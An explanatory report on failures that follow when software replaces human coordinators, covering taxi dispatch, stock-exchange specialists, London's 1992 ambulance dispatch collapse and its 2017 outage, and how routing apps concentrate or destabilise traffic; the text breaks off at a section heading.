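# Failure modes when automated systems replace human coordinators between many agents

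## What do coordinators do, and what changes when software replaces them?

Coordinators fit together the actions of many people or machines that share a task, a road or a market. For most of the twentieth century, taxi dispatchers, ambulance control rooms and floor traders did this by talking, watching and writing on paper. Software now does much of this work. It picks the taxi that answers a call, suggests a route to each driver, and posts the prices at which others can buy or sell a share. This has often made service faster and cheaper, but a fault in a shared program can misdirect a whole fleet, whereas a dispatcher's mistake usually delays one passenger.

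A *coordinator* is a person or system whose commands, recommendations or prices steer many agents. An *agent* is anyone or anything that acts partly on those signals, such as an ambulance crew, a driver, a trading program or an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to plan and take actions by itself). *Correlated failures* are failures of several agents that happen together more often than independent failures, such as flat tires, would. For example, one database error can send two drivers to the same wrong address.

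A *feedback loop* is a chain of effects that leads back to its start, and a harmful one makes the original problem worse. In a small example, a passenger whose taxi is late may call again, which ties up a phone line and delays the next order. A *fallback* is the procedure, often manual, used when the automated coordinator fails.

### Commands, recommendations and prices

In dispatch, the coordinator chooses an agent and orders it to do a task. Whether the agent can refuse depends on the contract. In *A Task Decomposition Model for Dispatchers in Dynamic Scheduling of Demand Responsive Transit Systems*, Rahimi, Dessouky and colleagues (2000) watched dispatchers at a Los Angeles company that carried disabled passengers in vans and taxis. Independent drivers could refuse a trip, but drivers on the payroll could not. The dispatchers let drivers choose which streets to take.

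Early computerized taxi systems offered trips to drivers instead of ordering them to go. *Assessment of Computer Dispatch Technology in the Paratransit Industry* (Stone, Gilbert and Nalevanko, 1992) describes how a driver saw the pickup zone on a small screen and usually had one minute to answer. Drivers who accepted had to serve the trip, those who refused kept their place in the queue, and those who did not answer lost their place.

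A routing app recommends a route and shows an arrival time, but the driver is free to take a different one. Drivers who do not know the area or cannot see the jam ahead have less freedom in practice, because they have little to weigh the advice against. The effect on any one road depends on how many drivers follow the advice, which the app's operator can estimate but cannot set.

Of the ways to coordinate, prices leave the most for the agents to decide. Surge pricing automatically raises fares when ride requests in an area exceed the available drivers, and each driver and passenger then decides whether the new fare is worth it. In a stock market, traders called market-makers continuously quote prices at which they will buy and sell, so that others can trade at once, but nobody has to accept those quotes. A dispatcher who orders ten cars to a stadium knows beforehand how many should arrive,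 though perhaps not what the drivers give up by going, whereas a company that raises the fare there knows what it is offering but has to wait to see how many cars come.

Many systems mix these forms. The taxi terminals of 1992 showed each driver how many calls and how many other taxis were waiting in every zone. The computer began to offer trips only after the driver had used that information to choose a zone.

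### The work of human coordinators

Before computers, a taxi dispatcher worked from slips of paper, one for each call, and tracked the cars on a peg or magnetic board. Dispatchers had to know the streets well and talk fast. A profile in the Norwood News, a local paper, describes Bronx dispatchers repeating the same rapid exchange of addresses and cab numbers hundreds of times a day. Staff lost slips, and in busy periods, as Stone and colleagues report, calls could pile up for 30 minutes or more before a dispatcher read them out.

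Dispatchers do less visible work besides matching cars to callers, and the Los Angeles study records it. The company received about 1,600 trip requests a day and dispatched about 700 of them live. At busy times, three dispatchers managed about 200 trips that were under way or about to start. They looked for a van that was near the new passenger and had its next pickup near that passenger's destination, relying mostly on judgment and knowledge of the area.

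They also handled exceptions. When a passenger was late to the curb, the dispatcher decided whether the van should wait, sometimes based on that passenger's record. When a driver failed to acknowledge a trip on the terminal, the dispatcher called by radio instead of assuming the assignment had gone through. If a van was running late, the dispatcher could give part of its route to someone else. The company also kept some capacity in reserve. Although its contract rewarded it for filling its own vans, it gave some trips to outside drivers so that they would still be available at the next peak. A program designed to maximize use of the vans would not have accounted for this unless its designers had thought of it.

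Rahimi and colleagues put the dispatchers' average accuracy at 96 percent, but also describe high stress, high turnover and errors such as sending an ordinary cab for a passenger in a wheelchair. In a simulation with data from Los Angeles operators, an automatic scheduling method was better at combining trips and keeping to time than the dispatching rules then in use. The company in the study already owned software that could build routes and insert trips, but didn't use those features. Its dispatchers also avoided a map display at busy times because it could take 30 seconds to respond, so what looks like a preference for human judgment was partly a complaint about slow software.

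Stock-exchange specialists did comparable work with money. On the New York Stock Exchange, each stock had one specialist, a dealer who ran its trading. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2008), an order of the US market regulator, the specialist oversaw the execution of incoming orders, conducted auctions and had to maintain an orderly market. To meet that last duty, specialists used their own capital as slack, trading for their own account when this would steady the price and otherwise holding back, as they were required to do.

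People working separately also tend to make different mistakes, which limits how far any one mistake spreads. The crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent, offers a rough test, because specialists faced the same pressure under the same rules. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, examined specialists' trades in 31 stocks. In 18 of them the specialist generally traded against the market's movement that day, in eight the specialist reinforced it, and in five the specialist took only a limited position.

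By the next day, the specialists were acting more alike. The specialist now leaned against the trend in 12 of the 31 stocks and reinforced it in another 12. In a separate sample of 50 large stocks, the share of specialists who sold more than they bought rose from 30 percent on October 19 to 82 percent on October 20. Selling is not a fault in itself. In the Los Angeles Times article *Stock Specialists Defend Role in Market Crash*, one specialist said that a rush of buy orders had arrived at the opening on October 20, and that a dealer who had lost money the day before would naturally sell into it. But this also explains why the dealers acted alike, since they had come through the same day with similar losses, and dealers working separately make different mistakes only as long as they are under different pressures.

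*The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out that engineers who design work for people usually treat variation in human performance as a liability to remove, even though procedures and automation depend on people who can adapt them.

### What software gains, and what comes with it

The case for automating dispatch was strong from the start. At the 16 US taxi companies that Stone and colleagues contacted, typical pickup times fell from 20 to 25 minutes to about 10. Individual companies reported smaller gains, with one going from 25 minutes to 15, another from 15 to 10, and a third staying at 8. The sample came from a trade association and two vendors' customer lists, so it probably overrepresents satisfied buyers. Still, nearly every measure improved. Companies handled more calls with the same staff, and drivers got a fairer share of the work. Dispatchers could no longer favor friends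 or take payoffs, and some dispatchers and drivers quit when the kickbacks stopped.

Each of these gains can turn into a weakness. A computer can send an instruction in a fraction of a second, so a wrong one goes out before anyone has time to check it. Consistency removed the dispatcher's favoritism, but an error in a consistent rule affects every driver the rule covers, while a dispatcher's bad habit affected only the drivers assigned to that desk.

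Scale creates a *common dependency*, which is a component, data feed or service that many agents need at the same time. In Los Angeles, one system dispatched four fleets with 530 taxis using a single file of street addresses. The designers of such systems knew the danger and ran a second computer in parallel, ready to take over if the first broke down. This backup does not protect against an error in the address file if both computers read the same file.

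Software also provides a view of the whole fleet that no dispatcher with a peg board could match, but that view is only as accurate as the reports it is built from. The taxi systems of 1992 could not locate cars automatically, so they relied on drivers to report their own zones, with some safeguards against false reports. A coordinator with wrong information about every vehicle can do more harm than one with incomplete information, as the collapse of London's automated ambulance dispatch showed in 1992.

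### Bainbridge's argument

Automation seldom removes people altogether. Several taxi operators told Stone and colleagues that the daily number of "exceptions" (events that needed a dispatcher's attention) roughly equaled the number of dispatches. A single trip could generate several exceptions, so the figure overstates the work, but the dispatcher's job had clearly become handling problems.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what automation leaves for the human operator. It mainly covers control rooms in process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argues that the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are an arbitrary collection and often the hardest ones, and the designer may have given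 little thought to supporting the person who does them.

Meanwhile, the operator's skill fades. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. They also forget knowledge they don't use. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained from earlier manual work, which the next generation would not have.

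The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the process. People who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

Watching the machine is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A good automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

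She did not recommend a return to manual control. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work. If such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. For slower failures, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on simulators. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

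The taxi companies offer limited support for her argument. They could return to voice dispatch if the computer failed, but fewer of their staff knew how. Total failures of more than a few minutes were rare, so the staff got almost no practice. The New York exchange kept people involved in some of the work when it phased out the specialist in 2008. According to the SEC order, the exchange considered human interaction still essential at certain moments, including openings, closings and very large trades. Some of these are difficult, but the market opens and closes every trading day, so the people responsible stay in practice for at least part of the work.

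Bainbridge argued from studies of plants and cockpits, and did not measure dispatchers or traders. Later work has mostly supported her. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three technology-dependent fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Studies collected in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) link sustained use of AI with fading skills and reduced vigilance. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that companies may also automate the junior jobs in which future experts would have learned. Laws that simply require a human overseer do not solve the problem. Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), concluded that people largely cannot do the oversight these policies require.

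### Three questions to ask of each case

Three questions help to check whether an automated system failed because it replaced human coordinators or for some other reason.

Software does not always replace a human coordinator. In *From hand-held radio to ride-hailing platforms*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that outside China's big cities, ride-hailing apps had not displaced taxi services that ran on radio calls. In other cases there was never much of a coordinator to replace. No control room used to give each motorist a personal route, so a routing app is fairly compared with drivers who choose for themselves.

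An automated system may have one coordinator or many similar programs. A dispatch computer is a single coordinator, and its owner can switch it off. The trading programs in the flash crash of 2010 belonged to competing firms, and none of them was in charge. Such programs can fail together if they form a *monoculture*, meaning that many agents use the same or very similar decision rules or models. The two cases need different remedies, because a backup for a central computer does not stop a hundred separate programs from reacting alike.

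Human coordinators do not necessarily do better in the same conditions, as the 1987 stock market crash shows. On NASDAQ, where several competing dealers served each stock, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms found that some dealers stopped answering their telephones. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that some automated systems had difficulty with the record volume. NASDAQ's automated trading systems also had a protective feature that halted trading in a stock when its quoted prices stopped making sense. On average, these systems could not trade each of the 50 largest stocks for 43 percent of the time on October 19 and about 53 percent on October 20. Many of the orders they would normally have handled went to the telephones instead and overwhelmed the dealers who were still willing to trade.

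## Why did London's automated ambulance dispatch collapse in 1992?

At 7 a.m. on October 26, 1992, the London Ambulance Service began using a computer to choose ambulances for the whole city. By the next afternoon, people were choosing them again. In between, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, calls disappeared or went to an answering machine, more than one ambulance went to some incidents, and other callers waited several hours.

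The fullest account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). An ambulance chief from South Yorkshire, a computer auditor and a former chief conciliator of labor disputes carried out the inquiry. Their report calls for some caution because the authority that appointed them was also responsible for the ambulance service, though they criticized the authority for accepting bland assurances about the project.

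### From paper to half a computer

The London Ambulance Service had 305 emergency ambulances and took 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. Under the old system, an assistant wrote each emergency call on a form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague at the other end looked for duplicates and sorted the forms among three divisions. In each division, an allocator chose an ambulance using a box of forms that recorded where each vehicle was and what it was doing. A dispatcher then telephoned the ambulance station or had a radio operator call the crew. The process was supposed to take no more than three minutes. Everyone who gave evidence to the inquiry thought it was inefficient.

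The new design removed most of these steps. The assistant who answered a call would handle it from start to finish, the computer would propose the most suitable ambulance, and the order would go straight to a screen in the vehicle. Allocators would step in only for the most complex cases. The computer therefore needed every vehicle's position, which came from a radio tracking system, and its status, which crews reported by pressing buttons. The inquiry team concluded that this could work only if the technology was close to 100 percent accurate and reliable, and that the developers probably hadn't appreciated what would happen if it wasn't.

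The system missed its deadline of January 8, 1992, so the service introduced it in stages and hastily added printers. Among the system's many faults was an error in a formula that hid every 53rd vehicle in the fleet, which the supplier did not fix until October. The service once failed to send an ambulance because someone had switched off the printer that held the call in its memory.

In the months before the collapse, staff could work around much of this. They took calls on the computer but kept paper copies, and they could correct a vehicle's status by hand or override the computer's choice. On October 26, the service changed all of these arrangements at once.

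| | Before October 26 | From October 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Screens, with printed copies and the box of vehicle forms as backup | Screens only |
| Area | Three divisions, each with its own allocator | One operation for all of London |
| Choice of ambulance | Allocators could override the computer | Staff used only the computer's proposals |
| Call takers | Passed calls on to an allocator | Some could send an ambulance themselves if it was less than 11 minutes away |
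| Control room | Each allocator worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher | Allocators worked apart from the radio operators and from the staff who cleared error messages |

The software worked the same way before and after the switch, so the two days offer an unusually good comparison. The system had kept running, though poorly, for months while people were in a position to correct it. It ran with reasonable success for another week after the control room returned to the earlier arrangement on October 27. The comparison is imperfect because the service also added call takers to each shift afterward, which would have helped under any arrangement. The service also made all the changes together, so nobody can say which did the most damage.

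### How wrong records became an overload

Few calls came in early on October 26, and staff could cope with the errors, but the computer's records of the fleet were already unreliable. Some status reports were lost in radio black spots, and the channels jammed when crews came on duty and logged on at the same time. Some crews failed to press a button under the pressure of an emergency, and others took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. These errors were much harder to find and correct than before the switch, when an allocator working beside a radio operator could find out that an ambulance was free and correct its record.

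Errors in the computer's records built up as incidents accumulated during the day. The computer proposed ambulances that were not the nearest, or sent several to one incident. It overlooked free ambulances that were listed as busy, so it had fewer to choose from and its next proposal was worse. It also put calls that crews had already dealt with back on the waiting list because it had not received the full sequence of status reports. These mismatches also produced exception messages, which control room staff had to clear.

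Exception messages that staff did not clear generated more messages, and the growing queue slowed the system. New messages pushed older ones off the top of the screen, where staff could easily miss them. At one stage staff cleared the queue to speed up the system. The inquiry team thought this had probably left more incidents without an ambulance.

The program also took longer to find an ambulance when fewer were available, because working out journeys for distant vehicles required much more processing. Allocators could make the shortage worse by trying to confirm a proposal, because once an allocator clicked on a vehicle, nobody else could assign it, even if the allocator was still trying to reach the crew.

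Meanwhile, people whose ambulance had not come rang again. With too few staff on the phones, these repeat calls held up new ones, and the average ringing time peaked at around 10 minutes. Wrong allocations also frustrated crews, who arrived late and had to face the public's reaction. The inquiry team thought this frustration might have led some crews to press the buttons out of order or take a different vehicle from the one assigned. If so, each lapse put another wrong record into the computer, which could lead to more wrong allocations.

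The system's problems were hard to fix one at a time. On October 26, managers tried to relieve the radio channels by telling staff to keep voice calls to a minimum. More of the computer's orders got through to the ambulances, but this did no good because crews and controllers who weren't talking to each other could not sort out wrong or duplicate orders.

### A surge in calls without a surge in emergencies

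Two days after the switch, the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the breakdown. She mentioned a dramatic increase in calls (Hansard, 1992). Tech Monitor reported 600 more emergency calls on the Monday than the usual 2,300 or so.

London had a normal number of emergencies on both days. The service carried fewer emergency patients than October's daily average, and when the inquiry team adjusted for the extra repeat calls, call volume was only 6 percent above the month's average. The unadjusted total was also within the range expected on 95 days out of 100. Most of the extra calls came from people asking where their ambulance was, so the surge was largely a result of the collapse, although it then made the collapse worse.

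The service also knew about many of the faults. By October 26 it had logged 1,513 problem reports, of which 81 were still open. Two of these were in the second-worst category, for faults that had to be fixed before the system could function in live use. One concerned the display of multiple reports of an incident. The other was an error in decoding status messages from vehicles, which would have directly caused more incorrect records. Another 44 were classed as faults that would worsen service to patients.

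### The collapse in October and the crash in November

The inquiry team concluded that the computer "did not fail in a technical sense" on October 26 and 27, although the team described the software as incomplete, poorly tuned and not fully tested. The team meant that the program had kept running and had, overall, done what its designers intended. It proposed the nearest ambulance that its records showed as suitable. The designers had assumed that those records would be nearly perfect, and the team believed that wrong records caused most of the bad allocations. Errors in the selection routine may have caused some of the others.

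The crash on November 4 had a simpler cause. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used a little of the server's memory each time the system sent out an ambulance and never released it. Shortly after 2 a.m. the system slowed and then locked up. The supplier had set up a backup server for the fully paperless system used on October 26 and 27, but the control room had since gone back to using printers, and nobody had tested what would happen to the printer version if the main server failed.

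Staff restarted their workstations, which did not help. They then listened to the voice tapes to make sure no call had been missed, and switched to paper. The disruption was small at that hour.

*Software is infrastructure* (2025), which argues for formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), treats the October and November failures as one event and attributes the October collapse to exhausted memory. Formal verification might have caught the November error through a proof about memory use, but it would not have helped much in October, because the specification depended on information that London's radios and crews could not supply.

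### Did anyone die because of it?

Press reports linked 20 deaths to the October breakdown, and NUPE, a union representing ambulance staff, said the untested computer had "directly led to patients dying". *Safety failure*, part of an academic text on medical computing, still repeats the belief that about 20 people died.

The inquiry team found that coroners had considered 26 cases involving the ambulance service since November 1991 and had not blamed it for a death in any of them. That does not prove that the delays were harmless. A coroner examines one death at a time and needs evidence that an earlier ambulance would have changed the outcome, which is often impossible to establish. If the delays slightly raised the risk for hundreds of patients, individual verdicts might never show it.

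Late ambulances were also common in London before automated dispatch began. Bottomley told Parliament that 64 percent of responses there came within 14 minutes, against 92 percent in the West Midlands. In one of the deaths that members raised in the same debate, from July, the crew had set out reasonably promptly but could not find the address.

### Was it simply bad management?

Lord Desai, an opposition peer, said the inquiry's findings showed a "very serious failure of management" (Hansard, 1993). Much evidence supports this reading. Consultants had advised the service to allow 19 months even for a ready-made system, and longer for a new one. Managers signed the software contract in August 1991 and wanted everything working by January. The inquiry team thought no software company could have delivered a workable system in that time. Managers also accepted a bid about £700,000 below the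 next one, from a group whose small software firm had never built a comparable system. They expected the computer to end working practices they disliked, such as letting stations decide which crew to send.

The service's later improvement also supports this reading. In 1991 about 50% of ambulances arrived within 14 minutes. By June 1995 the share was in the high 70s, according to a minister quoted in Hansard (1995). The service had gained staff, vehicles and money by then, but was still using no significant new technology.

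Poor management mainly explains why the ambulance service switched on a system with known faults, but those faults had caused scattered trouble for months without bringing down dispatch across the city. Dispatch collapsed only once the computer depended on its own records and the people who used to correct them could no longer do so easily. Managers were responsible for that too, because they decided how much to automate. A better-run project might well have produced more reliable software and still removed too many of the chances to correct it.

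Allocators still had to work with bad information after the return to paper. *Girl's death leads to call for sweeping changes* (Timmins, 1995) describes the death in June 1994 of Nasima Begum, an 11-year-old who had waited almost an hour for an ambulance. Allocators had to remember what each vehicle was doing. Crews queued for one of five emergency radio channels to report that they had finished a job, so an ambulance could be free without the control room knowing. That night two vehicles had the same radio identification, and one of them went unused for the first 54 minutes of its shift. The review of the case called the delay "inexcusable" and asked for a new control room and a large amount of new computer equipment (Timmins, *Labour accuses Bottomley over 999 failures*).

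The 1993 inquiry team wanted the service to try again with computers. It saw "very little wrong" with the basic concepts, but said the project could take up to four years. Staff would begin with computerized call taking and printed forms. Next they would get reliable vehicle information on their screens, while human allocators kept choosing the ambulances. The computer would start suggesting ambulances later, and call takers could act on its suggestions only once everyone had complete confidence in them. The team remained unsure whether running all of London as one operation was worth the trouble.

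The service eventually automated dispatch. *Lessons from the Failure and Subsequent Success of a Complex Healthcare Sector* (2010) credits new managers with a "radically different approach". But changing systems remained risky. When the service tried to move to newer software in June 2011, the control room had to work on paper until staff could restart the old system. Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012) reports that the second attempt, in March 2012, followed three successful live tests.

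### The outage on New Year's Day 2017

That newer system failed at half past midnight on January 1, 2017, the busiest night of the year. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) traces the failure to an upgrade 18 months earlier, which had stopped the database from properly emptying a store of deleted data called the Recycle Bin. Under heavy use, the process that managed the bin used all the available computing power.

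The 2017 failure was much more like the crash of November 1992 than the collapse of October. The system slowed until it was unusable, so staff could see that they had to abandon it. Bainbridge had asked for automation that would "fail obviously", and the 2017 system did this better than the 1992 system did in October, when it kept making bad proposals for more than a day.

Staff had also trained regularly with the paper fallback, which used the same medical questions on cards, but it still could not keep up. On a normal night the service took 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., but on New Year's Day it regularly took more than 2,500, about as many as it had received in a full day in 1992. Staff concentrated on the sickest patients and sent some low-risk callers to a medical advice line. Neighboring ambulance services could offer little help because they were busy with their own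 New Year's calls, so London began redirecting calls automatically to other emergency services, which answered 494 calls.

The computer was available again within 90 minutes. Staff then had to enter the paper records while new calls kept arriving, and it took four more hours to get back to normal.

One patient who died that night, Victor Bede, waited almost 50 minutes for an ambulance. Cooper (2017), in *Man dies after ambulance service computer crashes on New Year's Eve*, reports that the first caller gave up after nine minutes without getting through. A manager told the inquest that call volume and the computer failure had contributed to the delay, and called the wait "unacceptable". The coroner found that Bede had died of methamphetamine poisoning and said she had heard no evidence that an earlier ambulance might have saved him.

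In April 2017 the London Ambulance Service went back to paper for planned overnight maintenance. The update failed, and staff stayed on paper until 1:30 the next afternoon. This time the service measured no delays in answering calls or sending ambulances, and it diverted no calls. Most of the ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016 had also caused no reported harm. The paper system was adequate for a quiet night, and apparently for an ordinary morning, but not for New Year's. Reviewers from NHS England, the national health body, recommended that the service prepare for its busiest events by taking the computer down beforehand, where possible, so that staff could practice without it.

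## Do routing apps relieve traffic or concentrate it?

London's ambulance service could go back to paper because people had dispatched its ambulances before computers did. Private cars have never had a dispatcher to go back to. *The power of collaboration*, by two Google engineers (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), contrasts roads with aviation, which has control towers.

Apps such as Google Maps and Waze replaced drivers' own judgment and radio traffic reports. Drivers who heard about a jam on the radio chose different ways around it, some of them bad. An app gives each driver a specific route, based largely on information from other drivers' phones, so drivers making similar trips at the same time tend to get similar routes. Most of them do better than they would by guessing, at least while few others get the same route.

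### The best route for each driver and the best result for all

In 1952 the transport researcher John Wardrop stated two principles that are still central to the study of traffic routing. One is that when drivers choose their own routes, traffic settles once all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route would be faster, so no driver can gain by switching alone. The other sets the goal of spreading drivers across routes to minimize their total travel time. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, call the settled state a user equilibrium and the goal a system optimum.

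When drivers each choose their own fastest route, the average trip can be much longer than necessary. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes, while a second takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and 30 if half of them do. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes. If half the drivers had taken the first road, the average would have been 45 minutes, so self-interested choice made the average trip a third longer. On any network where each road's travel time rises linearly with its traffic, the increase is never more than a third. Where travel times rise more steeply, the increase can be larger, and Correa and Stier-Moses give an example in which it has no upper limit.

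An app that finds each user's fastest route pushes traffic toward the user equilibrium. It can help a driver avoid a jam when a parallel road is clear, but it does not bring about the system optimum, which would require some drivers to accept a slower trip for the benefit of others.

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make everyone's trip longer. The standard example starts with a network, also used in University of Toronto lecture slides, in which 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning through either A or B. Each route has a narrow road, where the travel time in minutes is the number of cars divided by 100, and a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and second on the route through B. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and everyone's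 trip takes 65 minutes.

Now the city opens a free link from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in just over 40 minutes. Other drivers follow, because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, while a wide road always takes 45. Eventually everyone drives both narrow roads, and the daily trip takes 80 minutes, 15 more than before the link opened. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85, so nobody does.

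A coordinator who could give orders could still use the link to reduce travel time. Total travel time is lowest when 500 drivers take the link and the other 3,500 divide evenly between the old routes. The average trip then takes 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the link opened. But the 500 arrive in 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 need 67.5. Any of those 3,500 who looked at a map would find a route more than 20 minutes faster, and an app that hid this route would soon lose users to competitors that showed it.

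The drivers in Braess's example all have the information they need and make no mistakes, so an app that informed drivers perfectly would not solve the problem. It might cause the problem sooner by telling everyone about the link on the first morning.

### Swings caused by late information

Traffic may never settle if drivers respond to old information. Suppose 1,000 cars leave a stadium every ten minutes and can take either of two identical roads. The trip takes two minutes on an empty road and ten with all 1,000 cars on it, rising in proportion to the number of cars. An even split would give everyone a six-minute trip. The app recommends whichever road was faster for the previous group, and every driver takes it.

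| Group | App recommends | Cars on road A | Cars on road B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | 520 | 480 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | A | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1,000 | 2 | 10 |

When travel times in the first group differ by about 20 seconds, the app sends all of the second group to road B. The advice was correct for the cars that had already gone, but every later driver now takes ten minutes instead of six, and traffic keeps swinging between the roads indefinitely.

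If only 200 drivers in each group follow the app and the rest divide evenly, the recommended road gets 600 cars and takes 6.8 minutes. The swings are much smaller, but the app's users still take longer than the drivers who ignore it, who average six minutes. This happens because the roads are identical and the app is reacting to differences that its own users caused. If a crash had blocked road A, ten-minute-old data would still be useful, since the crash would probably still be there.

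The travel times an app measures are always somewhat out of date, because it can time a trip only after somebody has finished it. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) describes a simulation of a freeway with a stalled car in one lane and a slower bypass. The posted travel time changed only when a car reached the end of its route. Once the jam was bad enough to make drivers take the bypass, traffic on both roads began to rise and fall in a cycle of about 17 minutes. Most of that was the time it took the jam behind the stalled car to clear. The two routes' travel times did not become equal, which a user equilibrium would require.

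Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, calculated how delayed traffic data can be before it causes congestion on two identical roads. In their model, drivers are more likely to choose the road that looks faster, but some still choose the other. With a short delay, the swings in traffic between the roads shrink until traffic settles. Beyond a critical delay, the swings grow because more cars enter one road before the data shows the buildup. Eventually that road holds so many slow-moving cars that fewer leave it than enter. Nearly all new drivers then choose the other road, which jams as well. The two roads could easily carry the same amount of traffic if the data were current.

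The researchers tested two remedies. Showing drivers an average over a longer period helped when the data was very late but made matters worse when the data was nearly current, because an average includes older data. Giving the information to fewer drivers also prevented jams.

Traffic can be unstable even when routing apps use current data. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, modeled an app that responds to congestion immediately and gives every driver a new route at the next junction. Traffic could still swing back and forth between two parallel highways. They proposed making drivers react more slowly, which an app could do by updating its suggestions less often. Making an app as responsive as possible may therefore make traffic less stable.

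Real drivers may not all switch roads together, as drivers in these models do. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had people play a two-road game with the same travel times as the stadium example, multiplied by ten. Groups of 20 played 40 rounds and earned more for shorter trips. In six of the groups, everyone saw how long both roads had taken in the previous round. Trips in these groups averaged 62 minutes, the same as if players had chosen by coin toss, while a perfect split would have averaged 60. Some players regularly chose the road that had been faster. Others regularly avoided it, probably because they expected others to crowd onto it, and the two habits roughly canceled out.

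The researchers also ran the game with 50 AI agents that all used the same small GPT model. When these agents knew only their own past trips, nearly all of them changed roads in every round, and the typical trip took 96 minutes. Reports of both roads' times cut this to 71 minutes, and a simple tip naming the emptier road cut it to 64. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers might follow the tip, about 96 percent of the agents crowded onto one road and stayed there, and trips took 95 minutes. The warning had a similar but smaller effect on two other companies' models, adding three to five minutes to their trips. Shared information did little harm to people who reacted to it differently from one another, while its effect on identical agents depended heavily on the wording.

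### A rush hour in three Italian cities

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome for *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024). They based the pattern of trips on GPS records of private cars and requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. The simulator modelled each car's movement through the city, including queues at traffic lights.

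The researchers raised the share of cars that followed an app from zero to 100 percent in steps of 10. The remaining cars took the fastest route with random errors added, to imitate people who know the city imperfectly. They ran each step ten times, with different cars following the app, and repeated the experiment in light and heavy traffic. They measured route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one car used, and carbon dioxide emissions, which also reflect stopping and starting in congestion.

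| City | Loss of route diversity at full adoption | Share of emissions on highways and main roads, from no adoption to full | Emissions per car in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% to 36% | Lowest at 70–80% adoption, with smaller savings beyond that |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% to 26% | 19–22% lower at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom; Bing Maps and Mapbox did best at 60–70% adoption |
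| Rome | 10–14% | 26% to 34% | Lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the app; above the level without apps at high adoption for four of six services, by 0.5–9.1% |

Route diversity rose by about 1 percent at most at low adoption, then fell in all three cities as more drivers followed an app. The effect on emissions varied because the apps sent cars to different kinds of roads. In Florence they moved traffic to a main road that had room, at least until it filled up. In Rome they sent more cars to roads that were already busy.

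Concentrating traffic does not always do harm. Cornacchia and colleagues also tested this on an artificial grid of identical streets. When all the cars had the same start and destination, the fastest-route advice reduced route diversity, but emissions kept falling. The savings leveled off only when the researchers added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first in the middle of the grid, because the two streams got in each other's way at shared intersections.

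Competition between apps did not help much either. Routes from different services overlapped by 76 percent on average, and letting drivers choose among several services gave similar results. Separate companies looking for the fastest route on the same map find similar routes, which creates a monoculture even though no single company controls it. TomTom's eco-routing option, designed to save fuel, followed the same pattern.

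These simulations are limited because the researchers requested routes for future dates, which the apps based on typical traffic instead of live data. In practice, an app can detect a jam on the road it recommends most and send later drivers elsewhere. Cornacchia and colleagues think they probably underestimated the harm, because real apps and drivers react to each other continuously. That is possible, since the two-road models show how such reactions can go wrong. But live data could also relieve some of the concentration, and the simulations cannot show which effect is larger.

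The comparison also depends on how well the simulated drivers without an app resemble real ones. The simulated drivers make random errors, which spread them across the city. Real visitors who don't know a city may all follow the same signs to the same main road. The results were consistent with smaller and larger errors, but the errors were random each time.

### Google's simulation and its experiment

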